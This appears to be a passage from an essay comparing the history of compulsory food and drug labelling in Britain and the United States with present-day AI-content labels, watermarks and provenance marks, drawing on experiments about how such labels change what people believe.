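The absence of a tracer can show that a product is genuine only if every maker of the substitute adds one, and makers may have good reasons not to. Dutch margarine firms could sell to people who wanted an unmarked product. AI companies face a similar temptation. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, think marking content is unlikely to suit the companies' business interests. They cite reports that OpenAI left ChatGPT's text unmarked in 2024 partly because it feared people would use ChatGPT less.

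Some laws now require companies to mark what their AI systems produce. But Young and colleagues expect that malicious content from open-source models will carry no marks, and that skilled people will be able to remove the marks other systems add.

Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 pictures are AI-generated and that four-fifths of those, or 4,800, carry a readable mark. Of the 5,200 unmarked pictures, 1,200, or 23 per cent, are AI-generated, so an unmarked picture is more likely to be genuine than one chosen at random from all 10,000. But this assumes that forgers use the same generators as everyone else. Someone who wants to fake a flood has good reason to choose a generator that adds no mark, so viewers can infer very little from a missing mark on the pictures most likely to deceive.

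Marks are more useful for measuring how much AI content is in circulation. Susser and colleagues compare this to testing a town's sewage to track a disease, which works without identifying who is ill. In the example, 60 per cent of the pictures are AI-generated, but counting marks would show only that at least 48 per cent are.

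## Did compulsory labels make food and medicine honest?

Compulsory labels worked well for simple mixtures, because a chemist could check the contents against the label. They were much less effective for medicines, whose makers lied mainly about what their products could cure, and they did not stop anyone from selling a dangerous product with a truthful label. In 1938 the United States therefore added rules about what some foods had to contain and what a maker had to show before selling a new drug.

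### What sellers had to declare

The usual British example is coffee mixed with chicory, which was harmless and cost less than pure coffee. Under the Act of 1875, a grocer could sell the mixture if a label declared it, but committed an offence by selling it unlabelled to a customer who had asked for coffee.

Similarly, nearly all American states passed a "pure food" law between 1880 and 1900, and these laws generally made sellers show mixtures and impurities on the label. But only half the laws assigned enforcement to a particular agency, and Law and Libecap regard the rest as symbolic. They blame this more on small governments and tight budgets than on pressure from manufacturers. Sellers could also avoid a state's law by bringing in food from elsewhere in its original package. Firms also found compliance expensive, and the director of a Chicago wholesaler told Congress that the business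 "requires a lawyer for each State".

The *Pure food act* (1906), which covered trade between states, banned any label that was "false or misleading in any particular" but made sellers declare very little. Medicine makers had to state the amount of eleven substances, including alcohol, morphine and cocaine. Food makers had to declare the same substances except alcohol. Sellers of mixed foods could usually comply by printing "compound", "imitation" or "blend" on the packet, and makers of wholesome foods could mostly keep their recipes secret. Sellers did not have to state a packet's weight until Congress amended the Act in 1913.

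A label could also make a weak drug lawful. The Act set standards for drugs listed in the official pharmacopoeia, but a druggist could sell one at half strength if the bottle plainly stated the strength.

### Why the states passed these laws

Labelling laws can help buyers, but they can also help established producers hold back cheaper rivals. In *The Origins of State Pure Food Regulation*, Law (2003) asked whether the state laws arose to inform buyers who could not judge what they were getting, or because traditional food producers wanted to limit the sale of new substitutes.

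Law's sources include censuses of farming, manufacturing and population, a federal survey of retail food prices, and the Senate's tables of adulteration tests. These figures can help separate the two hypotheses. If traditional producers were behind the laws, states with many of them would be expected to act first, whereas poor information would lead to more action in states where people bought their food from strangers and adulteration was common. Law found the evidence more consistent with poor information, though producers may still have had some influence.

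The content of the laws also suggests that they were not designed to get rid of competitors. A general labelling law let anyone sell syrup made from glucose, as long as the label did not call it maple syrup. A producer who wanted to get rid of a competitor would have asked for a stricter law. Women's groups and leaders of the home economics movement, who had no product to protect, also campaigned for the laws.

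Some producers supported compulsory labels, but Law argues in a later overview that this is weak evidence that they were trying to hurt competitors. Makers of pure maple syrup and their customers both gain when customers can tell it from glucose.

### Labels as weapons

Laws aimed at a single product have a worse record. The margarine rules that dairy farmers lobbied for went well beyond requiring sellers to tell buyers what they were eating.

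The federal law of 1886 made manufacturers mark and stamp their margarine, which informed buyers, but its tax and licence fees only made margarine more expensive. The fees were hardest on small shops. A grocer paid $48 a year for a licence, which came to about nine cents a pound if he sold ten pounds of margarine a week and less than a cent a pound if he sold a hundred.

Some states also made manufacturers colour margarine differently from butter. This had some merit, because a lodger at a boarding-house table never saw the packet. But other rules banned margarine from boarding houses, restaurants and prisons, and a few states prohibited its sale. These bans hurt working-class families who wanted a cheap spread and knew what they were buying.

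The whiskey dispute was about how much a label should reveal. Early federal bills would have made blenders show the "character and constituents" of their product, as makers of straight whiskey wanted. The blenders' trade association fought these bills, saying they would expose trade secrets. The final Act required only the word "blend", which it defined loosely enough to allow harmless colouring and flavouring.

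Baking powder makers had a similar quarrel. Those who used cream of tartar wanted rules that would disadvantage cheaper alum powders, although doctors disagreed about whether alum harmed digestion. A compulsory notice that a powder contained alum would have been true, but many shoppers would probably have read it as a health warning, which the science did not yet justify.

Manufacturers also kept legal definitions of food out of the 1906 Act. Chemists led by Harvey Wiley had been writing standards for what pure foods should contain, and in 1904 the Supreme Court upheld similar standards for imported tea. According to the FDA's *Food Standards and the 1906 Act*, whiskey blenders and makers of inferior foods feared that courts would use such standards against them, and senators friendly to them removed the standards from the bill. Wiley wrote that "the first great legislative victory has been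 won by the opposition". Officials now had to stop people misusing the names of foods, though most of those names had no legal definition.

### Names that escaped the rule

Manufacturers could avoid the unflattering word "compound" by inventing a name. The Act did not require the word on a harmless mixture that had its own "distinctive name", provided that the label gave the place of manufacture and the product did not imitate another food. In 1909 a jury condemned Mapleine, a flavouring whose maker had falsely claimed that it contained something from the maple tree. But the judge had told the jury that a name could be distinctive if it was "so arbitrary or fanciful" that nobody would confuse the product with anything else.

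A name that mentioned real ingredients was riskier. In 1909 the government accused Coca-Cola of misbranding, saying the drink contained no coca and very little cola. The company replied that butternuts contain no butter and Grape-Nuts no grapes. *Coca-Cola Guaranteed Under What?* (Munsey, 2004) recounts that two lower courts agreed with the company, but at the Supreme Court Justice Hughes answered that its reasoning would let a firm sell "chocolate-vanilla" containing neither ingredient. The FDA's history describes the ruling as a victory for the name, although Hughes's argument, as Munsey gives it, went against the name. The company eventually settled, made slight changes to its process and paid the costs.

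Jam makers used the exemption most boldly. The official but non-binding standard for jam was at least 45 pounds of fruit to 55 pounds of sugar. The FDA's *Advisory Food Standards under the 1906 Act* describes a compromise that regulators offered in 1924. They would leave alone any jam with 25 to 45 pounds of fruit if the jar carried a plain "compound" label. Many manufacturers invented names instead. One sold Bred-Spred, a line of coloured and flavoured jellies in attractive glass jars. It contained little or no fruit, and the strawberry flavour had hayseeds in it to look like strawberry seeds.

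The government took Bred-Spred to court in 1927 and 1931 and lost both times. The judges did not accept that it was an imitation of jam, even though its label had pictures of fruit. Other firms sold weak vinegar as "Salad Bouquet" and a paste with few peanuts as "Peanut Spred".

Sellers could also mislead people without printing anything false. FDA's *80 Years of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) describes ordinary noodles wrapped in yellow cellophane to look like egg noodles, and jars of chicken with a thin layer of white meat around the dark. Thick glass made one bottle of flavouring extract look as if it held two ounces when it held only one.

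Canners wanted a label that would embarrass their cheapest competitors. In 1930 they persuaded Congress to authorize quality standards for canned food, and a can that fell short had to carry the words "below U.S. standard, low quality but not illegal". Women's groups and home economists wanted a quality grade on every can, which would have let shoppers compare the better brands too, but most canners opposed it.

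### "Guaranteed under the Food and Drugs Act"

The 1906 Act led suppliers to print a notice that misled buyers about the government's role. The Act protected a shopkeeper from prosecution if the supplier had signed a guaranty that the goods were neither adulterated nor misbranded. Suppliers could file a guaranty with the Department of Agriculture and receive a serial number, which they printed on packets and in advertisements. A 1907 Coca-Cola advertisement reads "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drug Act, June 30th, 1906, Serial 33324". If the department assigned the numbers in order, it had issued more than 33,000 by the end of that year.

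The wording was narrowly accurate, because the supplier had given a guaranty under the Act, but the government had not tested anything. Lawyers saw early that the wording could mislead. *The Food and Drugs Act*, a legal guide (Greeley, 1907), included a section headed "Guaranty not a Government Guaranty".

Munsey writes that the government stopped such advertising as soon as it found out, which seems too generous, since the department had issued the numbers. The *Monthly Catalog* of government publications lists two decisions, numbered 153 and 155, that changed the rule for food and drugs. The U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Amendment No. 3 to the Rules and Regulations* (1914), a parallel rule for insecticides, gives the reasons. It called the notice "misleading and deceptive" because it led people to believe that the government had examined and approved the goods. The department cancelled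 the insecticide makers' serial numbers and banned the notice on their packets from 1 May 1916, with six months' grace for goods already packed.

The department gave no figures for how many buyers had misunderstood. It kept the guaranty but moved it to the invoice, where the shopkeeper who needed it would see it and the customer would not. Content Credentials could cause a similar misunderstanding if viewers take a valid signature to mean someone has checked the content.

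### Medicines and the proof of fraud

Many patent medicines contained what their labels declared but did not cure the diseases listed there. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the Supreme Court considered a medicine whose labels stated or implied that it could cure cancer. Prosecutors alleged that the seller knew this was false. The Court held that the ban on misbranding covered false statements about what a product was, but did not cover claims about what it could cure, even if the seller knew those claims were false. A medicine maker could therefore falsely claim to cure cancer without breaking the law, although misstating the amount of alcohol in a bottle was still illegal.

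Congress tried to close this gap in August 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, reprinted in *Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906*. It made a medicine misbranded if its label made a "false and fraudulent" claim about its curative effect. Because of the word "and", the government had to prove both that the claim was untrue and that the maker had intended to deceive. The Supreme Court accepted charges alleging both in *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States*, which tested the amendment.

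Intent to defraud is hard to prove. Banbar's maker sold the horsetail weed preparation as a treatment for diabetes when insulin was the only drug that worked. The government showed in court that Banbar was useless and disproved the maker's evidence for it, but lost because it had not shown that the maker meant to defraud anyone.

Food makers faced a stricter test than medicine sellers, who could sell a worthless cure for diabetes and escape the law by seeming to believe in it. In 1924 the Supreme Court condemned the label "apple cider vinegar" on vinegar made from dried apples, even though the maker had acted in good faith.

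The Act covered labels but not newspapers or radio, so medicine makers could also evade it by moving their claims into advertising. After the government acted against the claims on Lydia Pinkham's Vegetable Compound in 1915, the company later revived them on the radio. The maker of a useless cattle remedy moved its claims into advertisements after losing a seizure case. Prosecution had some effect, and seizures of misbranded and adulterated drugs rose in the 1920s and 1930s, according to the FDA's *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement*. But officials took action against one supposed gonorrhoea cure, Pabst's Okay Specific, 23 times between 1917 and 1934.

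Some of the most harmful products broke no rule. Radithor was radium dissolved in water, sold as a treatment for impotence and dozens of diseases. It killed Eben Byers, a prominent businessman who drank it for years. It was legal because its label accurately described it as radioactive water.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody tested its safety. The company then sent out 633 shipments.

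Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children who had taken it for sore throats. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining elixir. They went through thousands of order slips and found one bottle on a dead man's grave. Together with local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons made.

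The FDA could seize Elixir Sulfanilamide only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none, so it was misbranded. If Massengill had called it a "solution", selling it would have been legal. The 1906 Act banned added poisons in food but had no such rule for medicines. Massengill's owner later pleaded guilty to 174 counts of adulteration and misbranding, according to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*.

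A full ingredient list would probably not have saved many of the victims. Few parents would have recognized "diethylene glycol", and even Watkins had missed published studies showing that it could damage the kidneys. A label is useful only if somebody understands it, and in this case someone also had to do the tests.

### What the 1938 Act added

The FDA had been asking for a stronger law since 1933, and the deaths ended the deadlock in Congress. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938.

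| Problem | 1906 Act, as amended | 1938 Act |
|---|---|---|
| False claim on a label to cure a disease | Illegal only with proof of fraud | Illegal without proof of fraud |
| Dangerous drug with a truthful label | Legal | Illegal |
| New drug that nobody has tested | Legal | Maker must first show the FDA that it is safe |
| Food without a legal definition | Most foods | FDA can set a standard |
| Cosmetics and medical devices | Not covered | Covered |

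A separate law of the same year put another agency, the Federal Trade Commission, in charge of regulating drug advertising. Until 1962, makers did not have to show that their drugs worked.

The safety rule applied only to new drugs, which U.S. Congress (1938) defined as those that qualified experts did not generally recognize as safe for the uses on their labels. Drugs already on sale under the old Act were exempt if their labels still gave the same conditions of use. The Act also required adequate directions for use, but the FDA soon decided that no directions could make some drugs safe for patients to choose for themselves, so it restricted those drugs to people with a doctor's prescription.

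For food, the main addition was the standard of identity, a legal definition of what a food must contain if it is sold under its common name. The clause allowed standards that would "promote honesty and fair dealing in the interest of consumers" (quoted in Gordon, 2015, *Encouraging a Broader Narrative of American Pure Food Legislation*). Officials wrote these standards like recipes. Jam was easy to define because cookbooks going back two hundred years agreed on about half fruit and half sugar.

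In 1951 the Supreme Court ruled that a company could sell a jam with 25 per cent fruit, instead of the required 45, if it clearly labelled the product "imitation". The FDA had wanted to keep such jam off the market and regarded the ruling as a serious defeat. But the FDA's *Food Standards Under the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* notes that manufacturers rarely used the word, because products labelled that way did not sell. The "compound" label of 1924 had been just as unattractive, but jam makers could avoid it by inventing a name for the product, which became much harder once jam had a legal recipe.

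Recipes also gave competitors something new to fight over. When the FDA held hearings on white bread, a manufacturer wanted permission to add a group of chemical softeners, and makers of shortening, a rival ingredient, opposed it. The FDA doubted that the softeners had been tested enough for safety, but under the law it had to argue that they cheated buyers. Shoppers squeezed a loaf to judge its freshness, and in one test four out of five women picked the softened bread as fresher. A statistician on the side favoring softeners replied that the women simply liked soft bread, and the argument went on for days. The final standard left the softeners out. In 1958 Congress moved such questions out of the hearings by requiring makers to show that new additives were safe before using them.

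Fixed recipes could keep better products off the market as well as worse ones. In the 1970s the FDA encouraged fuller ingredient lists and reserved the word "imitation" for substitutes that were less nutritious than the original. These changes allowed the sale of fruit spreads with more fruit and less sugar than standard jam, according to the FDA's *Food Standard Innovations*.

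## How do AI labels change what people believe?

People believe a post slightly less when it carries an AI label, whether the post is true or false. Labels may also make unlabelled posts look a little more genuine. Coffee buyers wanted to know what was in the packet, so a chicory label gave them the information they needed. People reading the news mostly want to know whether it is true, and an AI label doesn't show that.

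### Do people notice the label?

Ofcom, the communications regulator, found that 85 per cent of British adults wanted online platforms to use AI labels, but only 34 per cent had ever seen one.

Experiments probably overstate how often people notice labels, because participants look at one post at a time and expect questions about it. Even so, when Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) put a small banner under each picture in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, some participants said they had not noticed it at first.

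People are also bad at remembering where a picture came from. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Some of the photographs had a credit, and some of the AI images had a label. Participants remembered the picture's origin poorly, many thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. Those who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even if the photograph was real. Prior distrust may explain some of that gap, since people who distrust an outlet may also suspect its pictures.

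People who do notice a label usually believe it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which 92 per cent of participants believed the labels they saw.

How people react to a label may depend on what it is attached to. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 60 pupils at a school in Henan, China. A simple label on replies from AI bots drew more attention to the replies and made pupils trust the bots more. On news posts with AI-generated pictures, a simple label made pupils trust and share the news less. These results are tentative because each group had so few pupils.

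### Belief in false posts

Wittenberg and colleagues ran experiments in October and December 2023 with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post, with or without a label, containing a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

Labels of all kinds lowered belief by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in October and 0.25 in December. A plain "AI-generated" label lowered it by 0.14 in October, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 44th.

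Those experiments used only false posts, so they could not show whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person judged 24 posts, which paired true and false claims with both AI-generated and human-made pictures. One group saw no labels, and another saw correct labels on all the AI pictures. For a third group, the researchers mislabelled one in three posts.

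Participants rejected 84.9 per cent of the false claims with AI pictures when the pictures were labelled, and 82.1 per cent when they were not. The labels therefore prevented about one mistake in six.

The effect looks larger in a German experiment. In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026, *Implied Authenticity Effect?*) showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts, half with real news photographs and half with pictures made or altered with AI. Two-thirds of the participants saw labels on three of the six AI pictures. When asked whether the pictured event had really happened, participants rated labelled AI pictures 0.09 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.27 standard deviations.

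*It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) reports experiments with AI labels on political images. The labels convinced participants that people had a smaller role in making an image, whether or not AI had made it. But the labels did not change how true participants thought the image was, or whether they intended to engage with it.

The findings may conflict partly because the studies asked different questions. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked only whether the event had happened, and a fabricated picture is a good reason to think it had not. Sanderson and colleagues asked about origin as well as truth, which may have led participants to judge the two separately.

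AI labels seem to have the least effect on arguments. Gallegos and colleagues had participants read AI-generated messages about public policy, and labeling the messages did not make them less persuasive, although nearly everyone believed the label. The label also did not change how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they would share them. This makes sense because readers can weigh an argument without knowing who wrote it, whereas a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it. A label on AI-written propaganda may therefore tell readers where it came from without making it less persuasive.

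### Belief in true posts

AI labels also make people doubt things that are true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested this on 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false", but they did assume that AI had written the whole story without human help.

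Later work found the same problem with images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people on political news posts. Labels on AI-generated images lowered people's belief in the posts and their willingness to share them, even when the posts' claims were true.

In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, too, participants who saw labels were more likely to reject true claims illustrated with AI pictures. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with a sensitivity score of 0.41, compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels (0 means guessing). That difference was only just statistically significant. The true posts were also somewhat artificial, because the researchers could not find enough real true posts with AI pictures and so rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true.

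*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample, a random one of 3,861 people in Great Britain in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. For half of them, the article ended with a line labelling it as generated by ChatGPT. The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4 per cent of the range. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it or general worry about misinformation.

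Wang and colleagues also had half of the participants read a short explanation of generative AI before the article. The results imply that the label lowered accuracy ratings by about 0.08 points among people who read the explanation and 0.24 points among those who didn't. Much of the drop may therefore be due to unfamiliarity with generative AI.

Giving a reason for using AI can help too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said the images protected someone's privacy than when it said they saved money. The images still reduced trust in the publisher compared with photographs.

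These penalties are small, but they fall on publishers who admit to using AI, and a dishonest publisher can avoid them by staying silent. Jam makers avoided the word "imitation" for much the same reason.

In a study of more than 400 people in the *Journal of Science Communication*, AI labels on science posts made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less so, according to The Debrief. This conflicts with most of the other evidence on false posts. The study is fairly small, but the result may be because some readers see AI as a good source of scientific facts, much as the pupils in Henan trusted bots more once they knew these were bots.

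### "Made with AI" and "misleading"

Wittenberg and colleagues compared two kinds of label. Process-based labels, such as "AI-generated", describe how content was made, while harm-based labels, such as "misleading", warn that it could deceive people.

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief (standard deviations) | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | October | −0.14 | None detected |
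| False | October | −0.23 | Lower |
| Manipulated | October | −0.27 | Lower |
| AI-generated and misleading | December | −0.34 | Not clear |

The gap between the "AI-generated" and "False" labels could be due to chance. The difference in sharing is more informative, because the plain AI label had no detectable effect on sharing, liking or commenting in either experiment. A platform that wants fewer people to share fakes will probably need stronger wording than "AI-generated".

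Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" lowered ratings by almost the same amount, 0.091 and 0.093 respectively. But the smaller text under both labels mentioned AI, so the two groups read much the same thing.

A platform also needs different information for each kind of label. It can label a picture "AI-generated" if the uploader says it is or a detector flags it, but somebody has to check a post's claim before the platform can fairly call the post "misleading". That label would be wrong on a harmless AI-generated landscape, for example. Wittenberg and colleagues used posts whose claims had already been checked.

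Even the neutral wording affects judgements of truth. In both experiments, participants reported that, on average, every label helped them at least somewhat to tell whether the post was true, although "AI-generated" gives no information about whether a post is true. A notice about alum in baking powder would have had the same problem.

### What happens to unlabelled posts

If some posts carry a warning, readers may assume somebody has checked the rest. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect in 2020. They put warnings on some false headlines and found that participants then believed the others slightly more. The increase in belief for each headline without a warning was about a third as large as the decrease for each headline with one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even when researchers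 explain the labelling policy to participants.

First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised the same worry about manipulated media, and several teams have since tested it. With AI labels, it is called the implied authenticity effect, in which people take an unlabelled picture to be real.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found a small side effect on unlabelled pictures. Participants who had seen a label rated these pictures 0.019 higher, about a fifth of the size of the label's direct effect. The gain was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, though the gain for AI pictures could be due to chance. More belief in real photographs is a benefit, so the side effect may be less harmful than it sounds.

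A real photograph can illustrate a false claim. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, people who saw labels on AI pictures were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. People whose labels were sometimes wrong or missing also believed more of the false claims with AI pictures than people who saw correct labels did.

Other studies disagree about how much labelling some content makes unlabelled content seem more authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports this effect. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, who suggest that text and pictures may work differently. Sanderson and colleagues found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images, but argue that labels both implied that these images were real and made participants more suspicious of everything,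 and that the two effects cancelled out. If so, either effect could become the stronger one as people get used to labels.

### When partial labelling backfires

Suppose a viewer sees 1,000 AI-generated fakes and 30 per cent are labelled. Assume also, as a rough estimate from Pawelczyk and colleagues' results, that a label makes the viewer 9 percentage points less likely to believe a fake, and that the viewer becomes 2 points more likely to believe each unlabelled one.

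The viewer then believes 27 fewer of the 300 labelled fakes and 14 more of the 700 unlabelled ones, or 13 fewer in all. Partial labelling would raise total belief in the fakes only if each unlabelled fake gained more than 3.9 points (27 divided by 700). The upper end of Pawelczyk and colleagues' margin of error is only 3.1 points, so labelling 30 per cent of fakes at random would probably help a little. If the gain is 2 points, the platform would have to label at least 18 per cent of fakes to avoid raising total belief.

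Labels are not spread randomly, though, because people who set out to deceive will avoid them. The labelled share could be 30 per cent for AI content in general but much lower for deliberate fakes. Much misinformation also contains no AI-generated content. The table applies the same assumptions to 1,000 false posts in each case. Its last row assumes that 24 per cent of the posts are AI-generated, which is Science Feedback's figure for TikTok.

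| False posts | Number labelled | Change from labelled posts | Change from unlabelled posts | Net change in posts believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-generated, 30% labelled | 300 | −27 | +14 | −13 |
| All AI-generated, 5% labelled | 50 | −4.5 | +19 | +14.5 |
| 24% AI-generated, 30% of those labelled | 72 | −6.5 | +18.5 | +12 |

In the last row, the platform would have to label about three-quarters of the AI-generated posts before total belief in false posts fell.

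The result depends heavily on the 2-point gain. If the gain is 1 point, which is closer to what Pawelczyk and colleagues measured for unlabelled AI pictures, labelling still backfires slightly in the last two rows. If the gain is zero, labels reduce belief in every row. The table also leaves out honest posts. Labelling would make unlabelled real photographs more believable, which is good, but it would make true posts with labelled AI pictures less believable.

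### Marks on genuine content

Marking genuine items can prevent the implied truth effect. When Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some headlines and "Verified" tags on others, the effect disappeared, presumably because readers no longer took a missing warning as approval. Nobody seems to have tried an equivalent, such as a "human-made" label, in these experiments on AI pictures.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues also recommend finding ways to certify authentic information, partly because their participants were more inclined to doubt true claims than to accept false ones. YouTube already does something like this by displaying "Captured with a camera" in a video's description if the C2PA record confirms it.

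Viewers may read such a mark as a promise of truth, as shoppers did with "Guaranteed under the Food and Drugs Act". There is little evidence on this. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Feng and colleagues with marks similar to C2PA's, in which participants confused the credibility of the marks with the credibility of the media. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the field, warns that viewers may mistake a credible record for proof that the content is true. It adds that how they interpret the mark depends on its wording, where it appears and how the display treats missing credentials.

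Supporters of the technology have added to the confusion. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticizes promotional material and public statements for exaggerating what C2PA can do. Young and colleagues, whose employer helped found C2PA, also describe general confusion about the purpose and limits of these tools. They recommend that websites for checking provenance show the public only high-confidence results and leave weaker evidence to forensic investigators. They also worry that people will dismiss legitimate pictures that have no provenance record.

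Audiences want much more than a record of origin. *Does provenance build trust?*, a BBC page about its research, reports that people wanted to know when and where a picture was taken, who published it, and whether and how anyone had verified it. BBC Verify, its fact-checking team, has published a video with Content Credentials that explain how staff checked it. A viewer who took those credentials as a promise of accuracy would be roughly right, because the BBC had made a claim about its own checks, but could be badly wrong to read a stranger's signed photograph the same way.

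### What short experiments miss

Most of these experiments took a few minutes and measured reactions to a label that participants had rarely or never seen. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that labels lose some of their effect when people see them repeatedly. They also collected their data in 2023, when many Americans knew little about generative AI. A short explanation of AI made Wang and colleagues' label less damaging, and using AI daily for several years may have done the same.

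The effect may also depend on how common people think AI content is. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, participants read Airbnb profiles that people had written. Being told that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. If people come to assume that AI helped make nearly everything, the label may stop affecting their trust.

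Trust in the labels could change too. In the group for which every label in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment was correct, 67 per cent of participants thought they noticed unlabelled AI pictures and 49 per cent thought they saw labels on human-made ones. The questions may have prompted these answers, but most participants expected even occasional mistakes to reduce users' trust in the system. Real platforms make many such mistakes, and a ten-minute experiment cannot show whether people who find them stop believing the labels or the pictures.

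The samples are also narrow. Only four of Pawelczyk and colleagues' 877 participants were 65 or over, and the average participant rated highly on internet skills. Older and less experienced users may miss labels more often or rely on them more.

These experiments also cannot show how publishers and forgers will respond to labels. A platform could learn more by showing labels to some users but not others for a year, then measuring what both groups believe and checking whether creators have stopped disclosing their use of AI.

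## How did brands, sealed packets and warranties carry trust?

A brand gives a seller something to lose, because customers who learn that the named firm has cheated them can stop buying from it, and the firm then loses years of profit. This threat kept some food sellers honest, mainly those whose products somebody tested. It did little for buyers who couldn't discover the fraud or had nowhere else to shop.

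### What an honest name is worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces a seller's promises and that sellers care only about money. Under these assumptions, a seller stays honest only if the future profit from keeping its customers is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating them.

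That future profit comes from the price premium, the amount by which the price exceeds the cost of supplying honest goods. If the premium is p a year, the interest rate is r and the one-time gain is g, the condition is p/r > g.

In the earlier milk example, whole milk cost a dealer 18 pence a gallon and watered milk cost 14, so a dealer who watered his milk for a year gained 4 pence on every gallon he sold. Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent, sales are steady, and all customers find out at the end of the year and leave for good. A penny a year for ever is worth 20 pence today, so a premium of just over a fifth of a penny a gallon would keep the dealer honest.

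At 18 pence, though, the dealer has no premium to lose and will water the milk. Klein and Leffler's main result is that a price that only just covers costs may not keep sellers honest, so buyers should distrust a bargain. This may help explain why even a reputable dairy company watered the milk it sold to workhouses.

Klein and Leffler also assumed that every customer would know about the cheating by the next purchase. Milk buyers rarely learned that quickly, so the table instead uses a yearly chance that customers find out.

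| Yearly chance that customers find out | Premium needed per gallon | Price of whole milk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2d | 18.2d |
| 10% | 2d | 20d |
| 5% | 4d | 22d |
| 1% | 20d | 38d |
| None | No premium is enough | – |

Buyers in the example would pay no more than 20 pence for whole milk, so reputation alone could keep a seller honest only if the chance of discovery was at least 10 per cent a year. A public analyst or a newspaper that tests milk can make a brand more trustworthy by raising that chance, even without prosecuting anyone.

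The threat of losing customers also fails to deter a seller who is about to close down, or who can cheat and then start again under another name.

High premiums ought to attract competitors, but a newcomer can't undercut the established firms, because buyers would take the low price as a sign of bad goods. Klein and Leffler expect firms to compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if the firm's name is ruined, such as signs, expensive shopfronts and advertising. This spending works like a deposit that a cheat would forfeit. By this logic, heavy advertising is evidence of honesty, but only if buyers eventually discover bad quality. Patent medicine makers advertised heavily and sold useless cures for decades, because many customers never found out that the cures didn't work.

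### Sealed packets

Many Victorian groceries reached the customer without a maker's name. Opie describes in *A History of Branded Packaging* how tea, sugar, cocoa and coffee came to the shop in crates, barrels and sacks, and the grocer weighed out and wrapped each order. A manufacturer gained little from making pure goods, because the grocer could add something cheaper before the customer saw them.

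John Horniman, who founded a tea company in 1826, sold tea in packets under his own name and guaranteed that nothing had been added. Merchants at the time dyed green tea because British customers wanted it to look green. According to the Horniman Museum's *Horniman's 'pure' tea*, the botanist Robert Fortune reported that the dyes were Prussian blue and gypsum, which were much more dangerous to the workers who applied them than to tea drinkers. Horniman promised that his packets were free of this "injurious mineral facing powder".

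The museum also says this marketing encouraged hostility to the Chinese, whose tea the company was selling. As with margarine and baking powder, a purity claim could be partly true and still exploit a prejudice.

A sealed packet stops the grocer from tampering with the tea, but the customer still has to trust the company that packed it. A digital signature on a photograph has the same limitation.

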